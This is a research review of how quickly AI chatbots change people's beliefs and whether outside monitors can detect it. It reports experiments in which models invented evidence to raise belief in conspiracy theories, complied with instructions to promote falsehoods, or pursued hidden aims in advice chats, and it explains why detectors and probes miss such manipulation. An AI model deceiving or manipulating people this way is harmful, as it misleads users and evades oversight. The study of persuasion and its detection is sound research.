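# How fast AI persuasion works and whether third-party monitors can detect it

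## What counts as fast, and what counts as detection

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do by communicating with them. In practice, this mostly means chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. In experiments, these chatbots have shifted voters' preferences, sold products, raised money for charity and talked people out of conspiracy theories. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that chatbots moved opinions further than elite competitive debaters did in the same kind of text chat.

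Fraudsters and covert political campaigns can use the same ability, so two questions matter to people other than researchers. How quickly can a conversation with an AI change what a person thinks or does? And can a third party, such as a relative, a platform, an automated classifier or a court, detect this as it happens? Neither question has a single answer, because "quickly" can mean at least four things and "detect" at least three.

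### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any attempt, fair or not, to change a person's beliefs or behaviour through communication. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or degrades the person's reasoning, for example by hiding something, applying pressure or exploiting a weakness. Deception means deliberately causing a false belief. The contrast between rational persuasion and manipulation comes from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). Google DeepMind's researchers built on it in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which treats deception as a special case of manipulation.

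Suppose a financial adviser, human or machine, wants a client to move savings into a riskier fund. The adviser persuades openly if they explain the expected return, the fees and the chance of a loss, mention the commission, and let the client decide. The adviser manipulates if they say nothing false but hide the commission, dwell on the client's fear of a poor old age, and press for an answer before the evening. The adviser deceives if they claim that the fund has never had a losing year, knowing that it had two, and the client believes them. The recommendation is the same in all three cases and might even be sound, so a monitor who knows only what the client bought cannot tell which method the adviser used.

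Manipulation is harder to define than the example suggests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a definition common among experts, in which the person lacks full awareness or understanding of the influence. But nagging and guilt trips are done openly, and most people would still call them manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses such cases to show that no simple definition covers everything. Defining manipulation as trickery excludes nagging, while defining it as any non-rational influence includes graphic warnings about smoking, which are not obviously manipulative. Two careful people with different definitions can therefore label the same transcript differently, and a detector trained on one person's labels learns that person's definition.

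Deception has a firmer definition, but that doesn't make it easier to spot, because a person can deceive without saying anything false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* lists silence and true statements that imply a falsehood among the ways to deceive. The adviser could truthfully report that the fund gained 12% last year and leave out the 30% it lost the year before, and someone who fact-checked every sentence of the conversation would find nothing wrong.

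### Four measures of speed

In persuasion research, the persuader is the party trying to change a person's view, and the persuadee is that person. A turn is one message from the persuadee plus the persuader's reply.

The most literal measure of speed is the number of minutes or turns before a view measurably shifts. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, let them chat with a persuader, and asked again. The median conversation lasted 6 turns and 14 minutes. This before-and-after design gives only an upper limit on how long the shift took, because the view could have moved at any point in the conversation. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) timed the shift more precisely by asking for a new rating after every message from the persuader.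 However, people who have to restate a belief five or six times in a few minutes may attend to it in a way they wouldn't in ordinary conversation.

Minutes and turns also measure different things. A chatbot can answer in under a second, so the person's own reading and typing take up nearly all the time in a chat with one. A human persuader needs time to write, so two six-turn conversations can differ a good deal in how long they take and how much the persuader says.

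A second measure is how far views move per conversation, regardless of its length. Most studies report this figure, but dividing it by the number of minutes gives an unreliable rate. A shift of 13 points in 14 minutes gives no reason to expect 26 points in 28, because the people most open to the argument may have moved early and the rest may not move at all.

For a bank or a fraud victim, the relevant interval is the time until the person acts. In one experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the people being persuaded talked about a charity for a median of 10 minutes and could then give it any part of a £1 bonus. The researchers chose when to ask for the decision and provided an on-screen button for making it. Outside a laboratory, the persuader has to get the person to the point of deciding, and the interval includes the time the person takes to find a bank card or ask a spouse.

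How long the change lasts also matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their persuadees again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of the AI conversations on political attitudes had fallen from about 13 points to about 2. Whether that counts as weak depends on the decision. A view that fades within months will not sustain a political movement, but one that lasts an hour can be enough to get someone to make a bank transfer. Follow-ups also help test whether persuadees moved the slider just to please the researchers. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a wish to please would not easily explain an effect that is still present months later.

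### Percentage points, standard deviations and control groups

Studies that use a 0–100 scale usually report an effect in percentage points (pp), which is the difference in average agreement between people who had the persuasive conversation and a control group who did not. If the conversation group ends at 62 and the control group at 52, the effect is 10 pp. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a shift of about that size to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring wine.

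That picture describes the average, but perhaps very few individuals. An average effect of 10 percentage points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 and the others didn't move. The average alone cannot distinguish these cases. The difference might matter little to a politician, but it matters a lot to anyone worried about a vulnerable minority.

Other studies use five-point or seven-point scales, or add up several questions, and their raw numbers are not comparable. Researchers therefore divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much answers vary between people. A 10-point shift on a scale with an SD of 25 is an effect of 0.4 SD, and so is a 0.6-point shift on a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5. Many papers report this figure as Cohen's d.

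A standardised effect can look small beside the raw movement in ratings, so the two figures can give quite different impressions of the same data. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people seek everyday advice from a chatbot that, in most conditions, was pursuing a hidden aim. Ratings of a related belief moved by about 16 points on average, ignoring direction, but Cohen's d was only about 0.15 and the median change was close to zero. Most of the gap is probably due to increases and decreases cancelling out when direction is counted.

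A control group is needed because people's answers change even without persuasion. People may place a slider carelessly, reconsider when they see the question again, or start at an extreme and then answer nearer the middle. If the group that talked to the AI rises from 50 to 62 and the control group rises from 50 to 52, the estimated effect is 10 points, not 12. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the conversation is the only systematic difference between them.

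The meaning of a persuasion estimate depends on what the control group did. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so the estimate excludes the effect of simply spending time with a chatbot. Moore and colleagues had some people rate a statement about social media after a conversation about an unrelated topic, such as dogs and cats. Akbulut and colleagues gave their control group information cards that already favoured one side, so their results show what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. Comparing that figure directly with one from a study with a neutral control would understate the conversation's total effect.

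### Three things to detect, three places to stand

A third-party monitor is any person or system outside the conversation that tries to tell whether persuasion or manipulation is taking place. It could look for an AI speaker, a manipulative tactic (tactic detection), or a change in the persuadee's belief or behaviour (effect detection). Detecting one of these is only weak evidence of the others. For example, a clearly labelled investment chatbot might change a client's mind about which funds to hold by giving honest reasons, without any manipulation. If a human swindler pressed hard on a client who then hung up, a monitor could detect only the tactic.

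Whether a speaker is an AI is a matter of fact, even if only a server log records it, but knowing the answer may not help much. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, so a monitor that detected an AI and told the person being persuaded might not reduce the AI's influence.

Identifying a tactic is a matter of judgement, for the reasons of definition above, but at least some of the evidence is in the words. Most evidence of a changed mind lies outside them, because people may concede a point to be polite, or argue to the end and change their view later. Shen and colleagues found that existing tools for spotting manipulative language gave almost no information about how far a persuadee's belief had moved. A deeper difficulty is that an experiment estimates an average effect by comparing groups, whereas a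 monitor has to assess the effect on one person, who has no control group. Even perfect ratings of that client's belief before and after the conversation would not show what the client would have thought by the evening without it.

Detection also depends heavily on what the monitor can observe. A bystander has only part of the exchange. For example, a daughter might see two messages on her father's phone, or a bank clerk might hear a customer explain why the money must go today. The bystander may know the person well and can notice unusual behavior, but hasn't seen most of the conversation.

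A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, can read the whole transcript and millions of others, but it usually lacks the context around them. In the conversations that Shen and colleagues studied, the hidden aim was in the chatbot's instructions, which the persuadee never saw. A company running the chatbot could read those instructions, but an outside monitor with only the visible exchange would have to infer the aim from what may look like ordinary advice.

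An investigator has the most information, including payment records, the persuadee's testimony and knowledge of the outcome, but arrives too late to interrupt the persuasion. Investigators also study conversations that ended in a loss or a complaint, and seldom see innocent ones that read much the same. They can therefore learn which warning signs were present in their cases, but not how often those signs appear when nothing is wrong.

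The speed of persuasion affects how quickly a monitor must detect it. If a 10-minute conversation is enough to obtain a payment, a monitor that reviews transcripts overnight can document the payment but not prevent it.

### Hits, false alarms and the base rate

A detector's hit rate is the share of conversations containing the target behavior that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of other conversations that it flags. Neither means much alone, since a detector that flagged every conversation would have a perfect hit rate.

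Most automated detectors give each case a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold flags more guilty cases but also more innocent ones. Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. Google's lesson *ROC and AUC* explains it as the probability that a detector ranks a random guilty case above a random innocent one. For example, five guilty and five innocent conversations form 25 pairs of one guilty and one innocent conversation. If the guilty one has the higher score in 20 of those pairs, the AUROC is 0.8. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

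The AUROC doesn't account for the base rate, which is the share of conversations that contain what the monitor is meant to detect. Suppose 1,000 of a platform's one million conversations are manipulative, and a detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. It would flag 900 of the manipulative conversations and 49,950 of the 999,000 others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
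| Manipulative | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| Total | 50,850 | 949,150 | 1,000,000 |

Of 50,850 flags, 900 are correct, or just under 2%. The share is this low because innocent conversations outnumber manipulative ones by 999 to 1, so the small fraction of innocent conversations flagged by mistake still far outnumbers the correct flags. The detector itself separates the two groups well. If the scores of manipulative and innocent conversations follow bell curves of equal width, its true and false positive rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

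The same arithmetic applies when security services use lie detectors. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains that the test's accuracy, the threshold and the base rate determine the number of errors. It concludes in an appendix that where at most 1 person in 1,000 is a serious security risk, even under optimistic assumptions about accuracy, at least hundreds of truthful people would fall under suspicion for each spy or terrorist correctly identified.

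At the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09% for half of the platform's flags to be real. Running a second, equally good detector on the flagged conversations would raise the share of real flags to about a quarter, but only if the two detectors' errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, since both would read the same words. It is more promising to monitor conversations where manipulation is more common, such as those just before a large payment to a stranger. If one in ten of those were manipulative, two-thirds of the same detector's flags would be real, even with a 5% false-alarm rate.

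## Experiments with a single conversation: how far views move in minutes

In most experiments on AI persuasion, participants rate their views, chat with an AI for a few minutes, and then rate their views again. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) set this pattern in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot in a three-round conversation lasting about 8.4 minutes, and believed it less afterward.

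Researchers have since reused the format with other topics, newer models and human competitors. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political stances. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested it on voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) returned to conspiracy theories but had the AI argue for them as well as against them. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders.

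| Study | Minutes | Turns | Effect (points out of 100) | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 14 (median) | 6 (median) | About 13, against a neutral chat | Six, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 9 (average) | 7 (average) | 8.6 to 11.8, against a control group | GPT-4o (two versions), GPT-4.5, Grok 3 |
| Lin and colleagues, US | About 8 | 3 | 2.9, between opposing AIs | A web-searching system of several AI agents |
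| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | Similar format | Similar format | 10.0 and 9.9, between opposing AIs | GPT and DeepSeek, plus Llama in Canada |
| Costello and colleagues, standard model | 5.7 (median) | 4 to 5 | Up 11.9 or down 12.9, before to after | GPT-4o |
| Costello and colleagues, newer models | 9.6 (median) | 4 to 5 | Up 16 to 23 or down 17 to 25, before to after | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 |

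Costello and colleagues print their medians without a unit, but they are presumably minutes.

Longer conversations did not reliably produce larger effects. Eight-minute conversations created a gap of less than 3 points between American voters who heard from opposing sides, while conversations that were probably shorter raised or lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points. The topic and the person's starting position seem to matter more than the length of the conversation.

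The rows are not strictly comparable. Both studies by Hackenburg and colleagues subtract the change in a control group. Lin and colleagues' main figures compare people who talked to AIs supporting opposing candidates, so movement toward either candidate adds to the gap. Costello and colleagues had no control group in 2026 and reported how far people moved from their own first rating. They assumed that beliefs would otherwise have stayed about the same, because in earlier experiments people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. The gap of about 25 points between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it doesn't depend on that assumption, because participants were randomly assigned to one or the other. The assumption is needed only to work out how much of the gap came from belief rising and how much from belief falling.

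### AI against human persuaders

A 13-point shift is hard to interpret without knowing how far a good human persuader could move people's views in the same chat window. In the 2026 experiments, which covered ten British policy stances, a purpose-built platform randomly assigned persuadees to an AI persuader, a human persuader or the neutral control chat. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was a human or an AI. Conversations could last up to 10 turns, and persuadees could leave after the second. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade by providing information, the most effective strategy in the 2025 experiments.

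Hackenburg and colleagues recruited increasingly strong human competitors. They began with ordinary members of Prolific, which supplies paid research participants online. Then they ran a three-week persuasion tournament among 1,154 other Prolific members and invited roughly the top tenth back. They also recruited elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and included four former world champions. The debaters chose the issues for the experiment, had three weeks' notice and were paid for about eight hours of research. In a later experiment on the same kind of policy question, the human competitors were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers and earned £140 an hour for taking part. Everyone except the first group competed for a top prize of £1,000.

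| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters came closest to the AI, but their effect was less than two-thirds as large. A second analysis, which estimated the AI's effect separately for each experiment, gave a slightly different lead over the debaters of 6.0 points. The AI had the larger effect on all ten policy issues, and no individual human had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

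Among persuadees who initially opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders. The 48% presumably includes people who changed their minds only slightly, such as from 45 to 55. A few would also have crossed the midpoint on a second rating without any persuasion. For both reasons, the difference of about 16 points between AI and human persuaders is more informative than the 48% itself.

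The chat window may have put the humans at a disadvantage. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. Campaign staff who answer voters by text message, by contrast, can paste in prepared paragraphs. Speed mattered, since an AI limited to human length and pace did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

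Canvassers and debaters might also do better aloud or in person, where tone and rapport can help. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this open, but they cite large experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and adding skilled, non-judgmental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive. A more serious gap is that the people in the experiments were all strangers to one another. The results therefore don't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a text from a friend or a doctor, with whom the reader already has a relationship.

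### What conversation adds to a written message

Much of the effect of these conversations may come from the arguments themselves rather than the back-and-forth. In the 2025 experiments, some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of having a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a message by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and that a conversation with the same model moved participants 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved readers by 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6.

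Conversation was about 50% more persuasive than a static 200-word message. But the message achieved roughly two-thirds of the conversation's effect in about a minute of reading at an ordinary speed, while the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The comparison doesn't show whether a longer message would have been as persuasive as a conversation, because the conversations contained more text as well as more interaction. It does suggest that a monitor watching for a long, intense exchange could miss a good deal of persuasion that happens in a single message.

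The same experiments, which covered 19 models and eight persuasion strategies, also measured how much a persuader gains by adjusting the AI. Telling a model only to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, while telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6. Giving the AI personal details such as the person's initial attitude, age or politics added only about 0.4 points on average and never more than 1.

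Special training helped small models more. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching OpenAI's August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A persuader therefore doesn't need the largest model or the cooperation of the company that runs it.

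Combining the most persuasive settings gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. These are estimates of what an AI built purely for persuasion could achieve in about the same time, so they are probably a better guide to a determined persuader than the average effect is. With these settings, about 30% of the factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all the conversations.

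These results assume that people will sit through the conversation. Participants received a fixed fee and could leave after two turns, yet they stayed for seven on average, so they don't seem to have found it a chore. But they had already signed up for a paid study. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would keep up a demanding political discussion with an AI outside a survey, and they cite early work suggesting that the most persuasive conditions are also among the hardest to reproduce in ordinary life. The figures describe the effect of a conversation once it is under way and don't show how many people would start one.

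### Voters and the choice of topic

Political persuasion is usually hardest in a presidential race, where most voters chose a side long ago. Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and asked them to place themselves on a scale from Kamala Harris (0) to Donald Trump (100). Participants named the policy issue or personal trait that mattered most to them and explained why. An AI then used these answers to argue for one of the candidates over three rounds of conversation.

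After the conversation, people who talked to the pro-Trump AI were 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who talked to the pro-Harris AI. The conversation lasted about 8 minutes according to the supplement, but about 6 according to press accounts.

News reports also disagree about which voters shifted by almost 4 points. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that Harris voters shifted almost 4 points toward Trump, and Trump voters about 2.3 points toward Harris. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points toward Harris. The regression in the supplement fits Bailey and Torres's version better. The gap between the two AIs was wider among people who started closer to Trump, and an AI that supported a person's own candidate had little effect.

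Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. The gap between participants who talked to opposing AIs grew to about 10 points in each country, but shrank to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland when the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence. Canadians who talked to the pro-Carney AI were also 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Mark Carney's party than those who talked to the opposing AI. The corresponding difference for Harris in the United States was 3.1 points.

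Views moved most on a question that few people had spent years arguing about. Massachusetts was about to vote on legalizing psychedelic drugs, and Lin and colleagues divided 501 people by their initial view. Strong opponents who talked to an AI in favor of the measure ended up 14.8 points more supportive than those who had a control conversation. That estimate rests on only 99 people, with a margin of error from about 6 to 24 points. Among people with less extreme views, those who heard the case for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who heard the case against it.

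Familiarity is a plausible explanation. By the late summer of 2024, most Americans had heard the case for and against Trump many times, so a chatbot had little new to offer. The debater experiments support this explanation, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue. If this is right, no single number can describe how fast AI persuades, because it will be slow on questions where people have already heard the arguments and fast on an unfamiliar ballot measure or, perhaps, an unfamiliar investment.

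Nature Asia describes participants as aware that the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the supplement, Lin and colleagues told participants in the American experiment that the purpose was to see how humans and AI interact, and that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental. They revealed the AI's instructions only afterwards. Participants could still have worked out the aim, since the AI was openly making a case, but the American result doesn't come from people who had been clearly warned.

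### True beliefs, false beliefs and an instruction to be truthful

The original conspiracy dialogues were reassuring because the AI used evidence to correct mistakes. If people respond to good evidence, AI might be much better at persuading them of true claims than false ones. Costello and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. Fact-checking classed 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. The AI argued for or against the theory and was allowed to invent evidence.

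The truth had no overall advantage. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. OpenAI's standard version, with safeguards, had about the same effect. When the researchers told it to promote the theory, it tried to in 97% of conversations.

One participant began 49% confident that the government was spreading chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. That confidence rose to 99% after a conversation in which standard GPT-4o supplied invented evidence. It fell to 10% after a second conversation, in which another copy of the model corrected the false claims.

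That example is extreme. In the experiment with the unguarded model, only 7% of people who heard arguments for a theory moved 40 points or more toward it, while 16% of those who heard arguments against it moved that far away. Large shifts were therefore more often toward the truth, even though the average shifts were similar in size. People who said they trusted AI were easier to move in both directions, and frequent users of AI were harder to move.

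Corrections generally worked, leaving people slightly more sceptical than they were at the start. But the correcting AI received the whole transcript, including the persuader's secret instructions, and participants first read a notice saying that the persuading AI might have misled them. An outside monitor would rarely have these advantages. Without this help, participants had noticed little bias, rating the AI that promoted conspiracy theories as about as unbiased as the one that refuted them.

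In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues removed the permission to invent evidence and told the standard model that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims in its case for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. When the model argued against the theories, its effect was 11.0 points, not significantly different from before.

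Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory. A review of such cases found that the model often ended up arguing against the theory once it had started to present accurate facts. But even when the model did as the researchers asked, the instruction cut its effect by about a third compared with the unconstrained version. The remaining effect came from mostly true statements, selected and arranged to suggest a false conclusion.

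Developers can build a similar restraint into a model, but most of the models in the fourth experiment lacked it. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all promoted conspiracy theories when told to, raising belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 complied in only about a fifth of conversations and usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was told to convince. All four models had their developers' default safety settings. A persuader can therefore avoid the restraint by choosing a model that lacks it.

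### Do people only say what researchers want to hear?

After ten minutes with an AI arguing for a policy, participants can guess which answer the researchers want and may give it to please them, which is called a demand effect. Having a control group chat about a neutral topic doesn't remove this effect, because that group gets no hint about the desired answer.

Hackenburg and colleagues still found a small effect months later, which is good evidence, as they argue, that some of the change was real. But about 11 points had disappeared by then, and the follow-up doesn't show whether that part was a sincere change of mind that faded or just politeness during the session.

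A wish to please is less of a problem for the comparison with human persuaders. Participants did not know whether their partner was an AI or a human, and both groups answered the same questions afterwards, so a wish to please should have raised both groups' ratings. It could explain the AI's lead only if the AI's longer messages made its aim more obvious or left people feeling more obliged to agree. In the charity experiment, agreeing also cost participants money, and the AI still outperformed the canvassers.

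Costello and colleagues cite earlier research that found little sign of demand effects in online experiments, and they also tested for them in their fourth experiment. Participants wrote a mock social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to post it. The share of people willing to post in favor of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after an AI argued against it. That share rose by less than 9 points after Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, and none of the three increases was statistically significant, even though private belief rose sharply.

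Costello and colleagues argue that if participants had only been trying to please the researchers, their posts should have changed along with their reported beliefs. This argument has some force but isn't decisive, because a person might move a private slider to please a researcher and still not want their name on a post about chemtrails. Whether or not participants were trying to please the researchers, a rating given minutes after a conversation is a poor guide to what someone would say in public. Even people whose private belief had not moved toward the AI's position became less willing to spread a theory after hearing the case against it.

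## When in a conversation views move, and why so quickly

Before-and-after ratings can't show when in a conversation a view moved. The timing matters to anyone who wants to intervene, because a warning at the third turn would come too late if views move at the start.

### Belief after every message

Moore and colleagues collected their message-by-message ratings on PersuasionTrace, a platform where participants discussed a statement with GPT-5 and then gave a final rating. The standard conversation had four turns and a 10-minute limit. The model always argued against the participant's initial side. Its instructions allowed it to lie but limited each message to 300 characters, or roughly 50 words.

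The evidence on timing comes from 84 conversations about a single statement, "Social media are making people stupid." Moore and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group the 84 sequences of ratings by similarity. One group of 44 people barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the AI's position on average. The other 40 ended about 44 points closer. Their views moved a long way early on, then drifted partly back and settled.

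The numbers below are invented to illustrate the two patterns. Both people begin by agreeing with the statement, so the AI argues against it.

| Invented example | Before | After message 1 | After message 2 | After message 3 | After message 4 | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely moves | 70 | 68 | 69 | 66 | 67 | 66 |
| Moves early | 80 | 48 | 30 | 34 | 37 | 36 |

The person who barely moves wavers by a few points, which might just be careless use of the slider. The person who moves early drops 32 points after one short message, reaches a low of 30 after the next and then recovers slightly. A before-and-after survey would record changes of 4 and 44 points. It would not show that the larger change had already exceeded its final size by the halfway point.

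The average movement across all 84 people was about 23 points, which is far from the average of either group. But there may not be two distinct kinds of people, because Moore and colleagues set the algorithm to find two groups, and it would have returned two even if people varied smoothly from immovable to very movable. They say the groups mostly reflect how far people moved in total, and that distinguishing subtler differences in timing will take larger samples. People who agreed more strongly at the start were also more likely to be in the group that moved, perhaps because their agreement had more room to drop.

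Moore and colleagues warn that repeated questioning may also have encouraged people to keep their ratings stable. Someone who has just answered 34 may choose 36 next to be consistent, so the repeated questions could be part of the reason ratings settled late in the conversation. The early jump is harder to explain this way, though some of it could be people correcting a careless first answer. The project's control group, with only nine people, is too small to show how much.

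*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) reports a similar result from a larger study, but with a weaker measure. In the study, 480 people in Japan discussed healthy eating with an AI for five turns, then reread the conversation and rated how far they had accepted the persuasion at each point. This method avoids interrupting people but relies on hindsight. When participants faced the persuader alone, their acceptance rose early and did not change significantly from the third turn to the fourth or from the fourth to the fifth.

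Sasaki and Inaba also showed that a persuader can influence when views move. In some conversations, a second AI called Yuu joined as a fellow listener, expressed doubts for two turns and gave in at the third. Participants' acceptance jumped at that turn, but their attitudes did not change significantly more overall than those of people who faced the persuader alone. Yuu's doubts had held acceptance down at first, so part of the jump was probably participants catching up. When Yuu never gave in, participants' attitudes changed less than they did without a companion.

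### One message or several

Randomly assigning people to conversations of one, two, four or eight turns would be the most direct way to learn what each turn adds. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) ran a similar test, comparing a single message with a full dialogue. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-5.2 then either argued against the theory in the usual back-and-forth or sent one message tailored to those reasons. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

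| Condition | People | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | 336 | 14.6 |
| Single tailored message | 364 | 11.8 |
| Unrelated chat | 203 | 1.4 |

Costello and colleagues estimate that the single message had 79% of the dialogue's effect, after adjusting for the control group and people's starting beliefs. The uncertainty runs from 58% to 101%, so the later turns might have added a good deal or nothing. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments, a 200-word political message had about two-thirds of a conversation's effect, which is within that range.

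The comparison shows that a large shift doesn't require a long exchange, but not that four-fifths of the movement in an ordinary conversation happens in the first turn. A model limited to one message may put all its best arguments into it, whereas in a conversation it can leave some for later turns. The people who received the tailored message had also already written out their reasons, so the AI could address them immediately. In an ordinary chat, those reasons might take a turn or two to come out.

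### Looking for the turning point in the text

Outside a laboratory, nobody rates their beliefs after every message, so a monitor has to infer from the words when a view changed. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) tried to do this by examining a language model's activations as it processed a conversation. Activations are the long lists of numbers that represent text inside the model. The researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the persuasion had succeeded.

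Jaipersaud and colleagues trained the probe on a small version of Llama, using about 100 AI-written conversations in which the persuasion succeeded and about 100 in which it failed. They tested it on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. These averaged about 20 messages, and the researchers knew who had decided to donate. The probe best distinguished successful from unsuccessful conversations around the eighth to twelfth messages. In a separate set of AI-written conversations, it did best in the last one or two messages.

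These were the points at which the persuadees usually announced their decisions, so the probe seems to have located stated agreement, which may come well after a private change of mind. In one failed appeal, its estimate fell sharply when the persuadee wrote "I just can't see doing that," then rose at the end when the two exchanged friendly goodbyes. The test may also overstate the probe's accuracy. The charity conversations included too few failed appeals, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more, and some of the probe's success could reflect differences between human and machine writing.

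Agreement in a transcript, even when read correctly, doesn't show who persuaded whom. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) describes debates in which people's self-reported opinions hardly changed, while the chatbot's stance moved steadily toward theirs. An observer who saw the two sides converge could easily conclude that the AI had persuaded the person. These debates also show that some conversations contain no turning point.

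### Throughput and the number of claims

The most obvious difference between an AI and a person in a chat window is how fast they produce text. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. A follow-up experiment tested whether this explained the AI's lead in persuasion by training the debaters to argue more like the AI and slowing the AI to the debaters' pace.

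The 43 debaters who returned had two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practice against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more fact-checkable claims, up from about 3 per conversation to about 4.6. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

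The researchers then slowed the AI down, aiming for 51 words per message and a 92-second wait. Because models follow word limits only loosely, they adjusted the target every day to keep the overall average near 51. For example, if the first 40% of conversations had averaged 60 words per message, the target for the rest would be 45. The AI averaged 55 words. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (± about 1.7). The slowed AI's conversations lasted 6.4 turns, almost the same as the ordinary AI's, so it didn't lose its lead because people left sooner.

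Since the platform assigned people to the AIs at random, this is good evidence that length and pace together produce the AI's advantage. It doesn't show which of them matters, because the experiment had no AI that sent short messages instantly or long ones slowly.

Hackenburg and colleagues favor an explanation based on claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The ordinary AI made about 37 and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The researchers measured claims on a logarithmic scale, so going from 5 claims to 10 would correspond to about the same increase in persuasive effect as going from 20 to 40.

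Thirty-seven claims in a 14-minute conversation is one every 23 seconds, far too many to check. People were also poor at sensing which persuaders to doubt. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

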